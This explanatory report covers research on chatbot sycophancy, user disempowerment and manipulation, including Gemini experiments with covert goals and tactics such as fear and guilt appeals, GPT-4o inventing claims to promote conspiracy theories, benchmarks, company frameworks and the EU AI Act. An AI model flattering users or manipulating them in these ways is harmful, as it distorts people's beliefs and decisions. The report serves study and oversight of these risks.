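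The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the chatbot leads her to believe the land is scrubland when it is home to endangered species. In value judgement distortion, she knows the facts but replaces her own view of how to weigh nature against the economy with the chatbot's. In action distortion, she still wants to protect the forest but submits a public comment, drafted by the chatbot, that doesn't express her position.

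Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion.

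However, these figures measure potential harm, so a conversation counts if the chatbot confirms a user's suspicion that his family is spying on him, whether or not he ends up more convinced. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to write things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people go back to tell a chatbot they regret its advice. Signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority, although this is only a correlation.

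Claude rarely made things up in the conversations flagged for reality distortion. More often, the user proposed something, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement. Nobody had given Claude the goal of influencing users, so these conversations were not predatory, but a deployer with that goal could exploit users' wish for confirmation.

The study can't show that anyone lost the capacity to judge. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by its outcomes and note that it can happen to people whose capacities are intact. They also note that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as with a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS. Some users wrote things like "I can't think for myself". But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether relying on Claude had caused this feeling or whether people who already felt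 this way were more likely to rely on it.

### Why approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than be accurate, was the most common source of reality distortion in the Claude conversations, and ordinary training can encourage it.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is leaving her job to open a café. The chatbot could praise her courage, or it could ask how she will pay the rent when her savings run out in two months. If the developer's raters compare such replies and prefer the praise even 55 times in 100, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score agreement a little higher. Reinforcement learning then makes agreeable replies more common. The raters choose within minutes, and nobody revisits their choices a year later to account for whether the café survived.

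Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 real conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential distortion of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false, so approval is a poor warning in these cases. It was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, which they often noticed and regretted.

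These ratings don't prove that people prefer distortion, since the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. They also don't show that Anthropic's training rewards distortion. The researchers tested one of the company's reward models on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and selecting the ones the reward model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much.

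In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic AI affects people in a conflict with someone else. People who got sycophantic answers were less willing to repair the relationship than those who got answers from a less agreeable AI, by 28% in a hypothetical chat and 10% in a live one. Yet they trusted the AI more, rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so these users may have been just as able as before to weigh both sides, even though they mostly heard one.

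Agreement from a chatbot may also make other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offers several perspectives without taking sides. If the effect in its title is common in daily life, it could weaken people's judgement indirectly, because disagreement from friends is one of the main ways people discover their mistakes.

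### Judgement once the AI is gone

To test people's capacity to judge, researchers have to take the AI away and see how they manage. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this capacity in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In their study, 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new ones alone.

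Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items they saw afterward, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

The evidence that this is lost judgement is weak. The main test had only four new items per person, so a fall of 15.3 points is about six-tenths of an item. No comparison group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain the result. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Lasting damage should have been just as visible then. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop came at least partly from fatigue or a short-lived dependence on the AI.

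The study is better evidence that people learned very little. The plausible range for the change in their starting accuracy runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so any improvement was probably small. Even so, 18 of the 67 participants began as sceptics and ended the month more confident that the AI was teaching them something. People were somewhat better at spotting fakes on their own when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, but the researchers examined 21 tactics, so this correlation may be due to chance.

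Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They randomly gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on a set of problems, and used the others as comparison groups. They then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

| Task | Solved alone after AI help | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without ever having AI |
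|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a screening test before anyone had access to the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

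How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the earlier test.

The skipped problems are relevant to epistemic agency because people control their beliefs mostly indirectly, by making the effort to look further. But participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and someone who gives up on a fraction problem might still compare two loans carefully. Missed practice may also explain some of the gap, since the people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. The test came immediately after the AI was removed, so the effect might last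 only minutes. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others (2025) in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this.

### Answers that make checking optional

Some critics worry less about lost skills than about people letting AI form their beliefs for them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls this "belief offloading" and sets three conditions for it. A person must adopt a belief because of the AI's output, reason from it or act on it, and keep doing so over time. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" crowd, though the newcomer's own values might have led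 to the cheaper Aldi.

Most of what people learn from a good teacher also meets these conditions. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates or frames the claim in a way the person would not have on their own, but good teachers do that too. A better test is how the newcomer reacts when a friend mentions that Aldi is cheaper. If the newcomer compares the prices and reconsiders, they have kept their epistemic agency, even though the original belief came from a chatbot.

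Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue more broadly, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that chatbots let users skip a decision that search engines require. A search engine returns a list of documents and the user has to decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people get "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

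Part of their case is that language models only continue text in likely ways and have no beliefs or grasp of truth. This matters less than it may seem, because people are right to trust a good thermometer, which has no beliefs either. Marchal and colleagues similarly note that on some philosophical accounts, a system can give justified answers without understanding them, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

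The argument about users doesn't depend on how models work internally. It gets stronger as chatbots improve, because people have less reason to check a source that is nearly always right. But some participants in *The Decision to Verify* looked up every answer, even though checking was optional.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, raise a related worry about treating AI as an oracle. They are concerned about "unstructured delegation", where people hand over the evaluation of evidence without any new habits to replace it. They don't object to relying on tools, and they point out that writing and arithmetic also changed which mental skills people needed. People normally protect themselves by remembering where a claim came from and considering whether the speaker is competent, has something to gain or may be lying. An oracle that searches, selects and summarises in one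 step leaves them little to apply these habits to.

The oracle argument fits predatory AI particularly well, because even a customer who is good at spotting conflicts of interest can't allow for one that the company hides from him. But the oracle argument, belief offloading and Epistemia are all theories about what could happen, and none comes with an experiment showing that people's judgement has declined.

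### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo answered their particular reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

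The journal Science later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says that the screening criteria described in the paper's manuscript did not match those used in the analysis. The researchers had reported the inconsistencies themselves. They said a reanalysis upheld the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Their corrected data, released in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cover 2,044 believers and again show a reduction of about 20%.

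People in these experiments seem to have responded to the evidence more than to the AI's authority. Rani and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that has published research using the method against antisemitic conspiracy theories, also credits the factual content. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the dialogues worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. One would expect this of people whose capacity to judge is working. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to newly emerging theories.

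The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The table shows changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three of the four experiments.

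| AI model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was not clearly better on average at debunking a theory than at promoting one. Large shifts were more common when it argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Participants thought the AI that promoted a theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the one that debunked it, and they rated the two about equally unbiased. Telling the AI to be accurate made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, probably because good evidence for a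 false theory is hard to find. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

The researchers then told participants how the AI had misled them and had a second AI rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant had been 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

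This shows that people could still revise the belief, at least right away and with help, but not that they would have questioned it on their own. A person who carefully follows the evidence and a person who agrees with whoever spoke last could both go from 49 to 99 to 10. Persuasion failed without evidence, which favours the first explanation. But people who follow evidence still depend on good evidence, and in these conversations invented facts worked about as well as true ones.

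### When is it rational to defer to a chatbot?

Nobody can master every subject, so everyone relies on doctors, scientists and journalists for most of what they know. Marchal and colleagues cite the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued this in 1985. A patient who takes a doctor's word for a diagnosis has not given up her epistemic agency. She would usually form worse beliefs if she tried to work everything out for herself, and the same can be true of someone who asks a good chatbot about tax law.

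Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is often harmless. A doctor controls a patient's access to treatment and much of her understanding of her own health, which creates the potential for disempowerment. Harm depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest. Medicine has long addressed this danger through ethical training and rules about respecting patients' wishes. A company that deploys a chatbot may have no comparable duty to its users.

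Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI deserves trust if it is demonstrably competent, if others can check its claims and show when they are wrong, and if it behaves in ways that serve knowledge. It should also share the user's aims in seeking information. A predatory agent could easily be competent without sharing those aims, and the user might never find out.

An invented example shows how reasonable trust can be exploited. A woman gets 60% of her factual questions right on her own. Her chatbot is right 90% of the time, except on the one question in twenty that concerns its sponsor's products, where it is right only 30% of the time. If she always defers to it, she will be right 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87% of the time, far more often than on her own. Her overall results will keep giving her reason to trust the chatbot, but on questions about the sponsor's products she would be twice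 as likely to be right on her own.

Her best policy is to judge questions that involve the sponsor's products for herself and defer to the chatbot on everything else. This raises her overall accuracy only from 87% to 88.5%, but those questions may be the ones that decide how she spends her money. To follow the policy, she has to know that there is a sponsor and what it sells. If the sponsorship is secret, she can't tell which answers it affects, and so can't tell when deferring stops being rational.

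A second opinion on a chatbot's answer would help, as it does with a doctor's, provided that it is independent. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most chatbot users rely on a few: ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A friend who seems to confirm a chatbot's answer may have asked the same chatbot.

Deference is also harder to justify on questions of value. Users in the Claude conversations often asked things like "am I wrong" or "what should I do" about a partner. A chatbot may know more than they do about what tends to happen after a separation, but it can't discover for them how much they value the relationship. Some would say the same of priests and therapists, whose advice others gladly follow. Following such advice seems reasonable as long as the person could recognise when it doesn't suit them and reject it.

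People can safely forget how to navigate by the stars because they can tell when GPS has sent them to the wrong place. The comparison with chatbots is also limited here, because the skill people most need to keep is telling when to trust the chatbot. Without that skill, they can't defer rationally to anyone. The experiments with fractions did not test it. Spotting fake news is a more similar skill, but the evidence so far that it declines comes from 67 people, with no comparison group.

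## How is manipulation measured, and what do AI companies do about it?

Developers have to decide whether to release a new model long before anyone can know how years of use will affect people's judgement, so they need a test that produces results within weeks. Regulators need one too, because a ban on manipulation is hard to enforce unless inspectors and companies can agree on whether a particular chatbot has broken it.

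Testers can examine the process, by counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics, or the outcome, by measuring how many people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. Akbulut and colleagues call the first measure propensity and the second efficacy.

Suppose the boiler chatbot keeps playing on a man's fears for his baby daughter, and he has his old boiler repaired anyway. Counting the chatbot's tactics would detect the attempt, but counting sales would not. Akbulut and colleagues regard such an attempt as harmful even when it fails, because it tries to bypass the man's ability to decide for himself. Sales would also rise if the chatbot honestly told people with dangerous boilers to replace them, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove manipulation.

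### Gemini against the flip cards

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the public policy experiments, the model argued for or against proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, participants divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one, and the model promoted one of the two. In the health experiments, it promoted one of two food supplements.

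About a third of the participants talked to a Gemini model that was given a covert goal and told to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to one that was given only the goal and told not to deceive. The control group read short written arguments on flip cards. These arguments were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the conversation's full effect.

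Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after. They then chose whether to take actions that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition, donating part of their bonus, investing it, or giving some of it up for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants this at the end.

An AI judge then read every reply Gemini had given in the public policy experiments, looking for eight tactics:

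- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- vilifying or scapegoating a group of people
- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- sowing doubt about the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform

It found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had not. Fear, guilt and vilification were the most common. The 8.8% is perhaps more troubling, because the prompt in those cases set a goal and forbade deception, and a business could write one like it without meaning any harm.

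### How many people changed their minds?

The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 30 of 100 people change their minds after reading flip cards, and 46 of 100 do so after talking to an AI. The odds are the number who change their minds divided by the number who don't, which is 30/70, or 0.43, for the cards and 46/54, or 0.85, for the AI. Dividing 0.85 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean the AI changed fewer minds than the cards. A ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many people changed their minds, since 46 is only about one and a half times 30.

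The invented case is close to the public policy results. The table shows the share of people in each category, calculated from the researchers' counts, with odds ratios relative to the flip cards in brackets. "Switched" covers people who started on the opposite side from the argument and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" covers people who were neutral or already leaned towards the argument's side and moved at least half the remaining distance in that direction.

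| Outcome | Flip cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
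| Health: switched | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini was most effective in finance, where it also got more people to commit money to their choice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details better than cards could. If so, some of the effect came from better understanding rather than manipulation, and measuring whether people changed their minds can't distinguish the two.

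In public policy, Gemini persuaded more people to sign a petition than the cards did (39 to 40%, compared with 34%), but the small increase in donations could be due to chance. People's actions generally changed less than their stated beliefs.

On health, the results were partly reversed. Without instructions to manipulate, Gemini strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did. One likely reason is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results. Participants also rated Gemini as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other two areas, which the researchers think may come from its built-in caution about the subject. But people may still be vulnerable to manipulation about their health. When instructed to manipulate,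 Gemini got 55% of the participants who disagreed with it to switch, compared with 46% for the cards.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other on only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to sign up, pay or donate. Because these comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who only read cards, they show that the populations responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but can't show that AI influences people more in one country than in another. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model tested on British volunteers will have the same effect in India.

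### Do manipulative tactics work?

When Gemini was told to manipulate people on public policy, the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic more than tripled, but the instruction made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict whether it succeeds.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to shift in the direction Gemini was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it vilified a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

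The evidence for the general conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the researchers counted tactics only in the public policy conversations. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate did improve Gemini's results on three of the eight measures. They raised the share of people who strengthened their choice of fund from 42% to 49%, the share who strengthened their choice of supplement from 50% to 59%, and the share who switched supplements from 41% to 55%. Manipulation may well work only on some subjects. Counting the tactics in the health conversations would help to show whether they caused the extra success.

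The public policy result means that an auditor shouldn't clear a model just because it uses few of the listed tactics. The chatbot in the bookshop experiment steered people mainly by praising one book and describing its rivals flatly. Neither habit is on the list of eight tactics, so an auditor using the list might well have passed it. An auditor who measured only whether people changed their minds would wrongly pass a model that tried to frighten people without success, and might wrongly fail one that explained things well.

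Even counting the tactics is hard. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones, little better than chance. People disagree about these cases too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, academic experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary reviewers was slightly below zero. A law that capped manipulative replies at, for example, 5% would lead to disputes over which replies to count.

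Outcome tests have a different problem, because researchers can't ethically do people serious harm to find out whether a model can. They have to use small bonuses and invented supplements, then guess how the results carry over to life savings and real illnesses. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind has released the materials for the experiments, so a regulator or a rival company could run them on other models. DeepMind plans to test audio, video and images next, and is looking for ethical ways to study conversations about deeply held beliefs.

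### Automated benchmarks

Experiments with thousands of people take time and money, which is a problem for developers who may want to test every version of a model. Automated benchmarks are much cheaper. *DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for six dark patterns, including sycophancy, attempts to keep the user talking and the promotion of a brand. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with safe and unsafe replies and expert notes. It is also meant to grade the strength of the manipulation and identify whom it affects, whereas many earlier safety benchmarks gave only a pass or a fail. But it averages fewer than 60 examples per category, so it covers only a small part of what a chatbot might say.

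DarkBench evaluates one reply at a time. That is enough to catch flattery, but manipulation that adapts to the user's reactions would show only over several turns. Other benchmarks cover whole conversations by having a second AI play the user. Akbulut and colleagues also did this with Gemini. Their AI judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only the goal. Both rates are more than double those in conversations with real people. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to simulated users behaving differently from humans, although they could also push Gemini harder when no real people were involved. Either way, developers can't assume that their customers will encounter manipulation at the rate measured in simulations.

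No benchmark of this sort can measure efficacy, because none includes a person whose mind could change. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation with MakeMeSay, a word game devised by OpenAI in which one model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword. The attacker may not say the word, and it loses if the other model guesses what the word is. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older, smaller Grok. xAI calls the game "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark" and infers from the poor result that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

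That inference is weak. The earlier Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, yet it clearly shifted people's political opinions in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Tricking a small language model into saying a word evidently takes different skills from persuading a voter. The system card also mentions no score at which xAI would hold a model back. Outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20 for refusals and deception, but the card reports no outside test of manipulation.

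### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the list of severe risks for which it tests its most advanced models. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a good deal.

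An alert level below the threshold is meant to give early warning. When a model reaches it, the company assesses how close the model is to the threshold and draws up a plan. The plan may be to add new safeguards or, if the company thinks the danger is still remote, to adjust the alert level.

If a model reaches the full threshold, Google DeepMind would also develop safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, identity checks on users and action against abusive accounts. It would write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it recommends tighter security to prevent theft of the model. It could release the model publicly only after an internal governance body had accepted the remaining risk. That body may consider whether a rival's model is already as capable and less well protected, since another such model would then add less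 danger. If a model posed a material risk to public safety that the company had not dealt with, Google DeepMind says it would "aim to" tell the appropriate government authorities.

Google DeepMind sets the threshold, runs the main test and decides whether its model has passed. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK that compared AI conversations to flip cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The company concluded that the results were not close to the alert level, but the report doesn't give that level as a number, so outsiders can't check how close they were.

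According to the same report, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision, with no side to argue for. This had little effect on the verdict, because the company judges the threshold mainly by whether manipulation works, and it saw no sign that the extra tactics had worked. It promised to keep monitoring them. Judging by efficacy is defensible for a threshold about severe harm, but it means that a model can become more manipulative from one version to the next without crossing the threshold.

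The 610 people in the test could sign petitions and donate to causes, as in the policy part of the larger study. The report describes no test with investments, the area in which Akbulut and colleagues later found the largest effects. Independent testers, whom the report doesn't name, sent Gemini about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies. This is a useful check on what the model will write for a malicious user, but it doesn't measure how much the model can influence somebody in conversation. Google has released many models since, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 2026, so the 2025 results no longer describe its most capable model.

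The words "severe scale" also exclude most of what makes a conversational agent predatory. If a lender used Gemini to talk a few thousand people into bad loans, it would do real damage, but the model would remain far below the threshold. Google says its other safety practices deal with lesser risks.

### OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework

OpenAI once had a comparable safeguard. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, it graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk, so it could in principle have withheld a model for being too persuasive.

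The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of risk, and persuasion is not one of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion would have difficulty meeting the last criterion. Most of the opinion change in the experiments faded within a month, and a slow decline in public trust would be neither immediate nor obviously permanent. Because the framework is built around sudden catastrophes, it will tend to miss harm that accumulates over many conversations.

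OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company will handle persuasion outside that framework, through its Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI does the checking itself and could retrain a model or close an account as a result. None of these measures includes a test result that would delay a release, and the investigations start only once people are using the model.

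*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion is not even among the new Research Categories. These categories cover risks that OpenAI does not yet track but is developing ways to evaluate, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. The critique counts the persuasion category among the best features of the original framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Google DeepMind added its own threshold five months after OpenAI dropped the category.

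The limits on campaigning would not affect a shop or a lender, so the Model Spec is the main safeguard for their customers. The October 2025 version outlines how OpenAI's models should behave, both in the company's own products and when other businesses build on them (OpenAI, 2025). One stated aim is for models to meet the needs of "users and developers". Both groups usually want helpful answers, but in a predatory chatbot their needs conflict. The customer's protection then depends on whether the model puts the user first when the developer has instructed it not to in the system prompt.

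Companies can test how readily a model cooperates with misuse, and xAI's results suggest that newer models don't always do better. In an automated audit, xAI also tested its models with system prompts that encouraged them to cooperate. With those prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of the scenarios in which it acted as an agent, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. The audit covered misuse in general rather than manipulation. xAI attributes the rise to Grok 4.20 being better at following system prompts, which honest businesses also want.

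## What does European law forbid, and what would new proposals add?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. The ban applies only when the harm is serious, so it doesn't cover most hidden selling, which falls under older consumer law. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the core of that consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act.

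### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has four elements, and an AI system breaks it only if all four are present:

- The system uses a subliminal technique, which works below a person's awareness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
- The technique materially distorts somebody's behaviour, or has that aim.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
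- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities have to assess each case individually. They can consult the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, but these are not binding.

The guidelines' examples of deceptive techniques include a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The guidelines explain that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people's feedback rewarded them. So a companion chatbot that learned to make guilt-inducing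 pleas because its developer rewarded long conversations could break the ban even if nobody wrote them. An ordinary false answer is less likely to count as deception, particularly if the company has warned users that its chatbot makes mistakes.

The second and third elements concern decisions, so a chatbot that only changes someone's opinion of a basic income is probably outside the ban until that opinion affects what they do. These elements are also hard to prove, because a randomised experiment can show that a chatbot makes more people buy a product, but not what a particular customer would have done without it.

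Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to a summary of the guidelines by the European Platform for Rehabilitation (EPR). Authorities must also consider how long the harm lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the people affected are. The tests of distortion and harm make the ban on "manipulative AI" much narrower than it sounds. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide to the bans, observes that such a ban sounds as if it would cover most of the modern consumer internet.

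The European Commission treats persuasion as lawful, even when it appeals to emotions as well as reason, if the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it freely. The legal researcher Théo Antunes reserves the word "persuasion" for AI that tries to convince "through logical reasoning", according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. A boiler company's chatbot that gave accurate prices and mentioned how unpleasant a cold house is in January could meet the Commission's standard but not Antunes's.

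A chatbot can fail the Commission's standard for lawful persuasion without breaking the ban if the harm is too small. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Quitting may cause stress and discomfort, but this is not significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) does not apply. The chatbot would still be predatory if it hid its goal, so Article 5 protects people against the worst results of manipulation more than it protects their epistemic agency.

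Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative or deceptive technique, but only if it distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. One example in the guidelines is an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at desperate people in poor postcodes. Debt and temporary unemployment can count as specific situations, but loneliness doesn't because it can affect anyone. A system that exploits loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a).

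### A sponsored book and a ruinous payment

Suppose a bookshop uses the chatbot from the sponsored-book experiment, which has secret instructions to promote certain titles. Suppose also that a companion app falsely tells a lonely 79-year-old widower with early dementia that it will delete his companion on Friday unless he pays €20,000, most of his savings.

| Element | Bookshop chatbot | Companion app |
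|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably deceptive, since it hides a sales goal | Deceptive, since the threat is false |
| Distorted behaviour | About 41 in 100 shoppers switch to a sponsored book | He hands over money he needs to live on |
| Impaired decision | Probably, since shoppers don't know a sponsor is involved | Yes, since he believes he is saving his companion |
| Significant harm | No, since a book costs about $7 | Yes, since he loses most of his savings |
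| Result under Article 5(1)(a) | Not banned | Banned |

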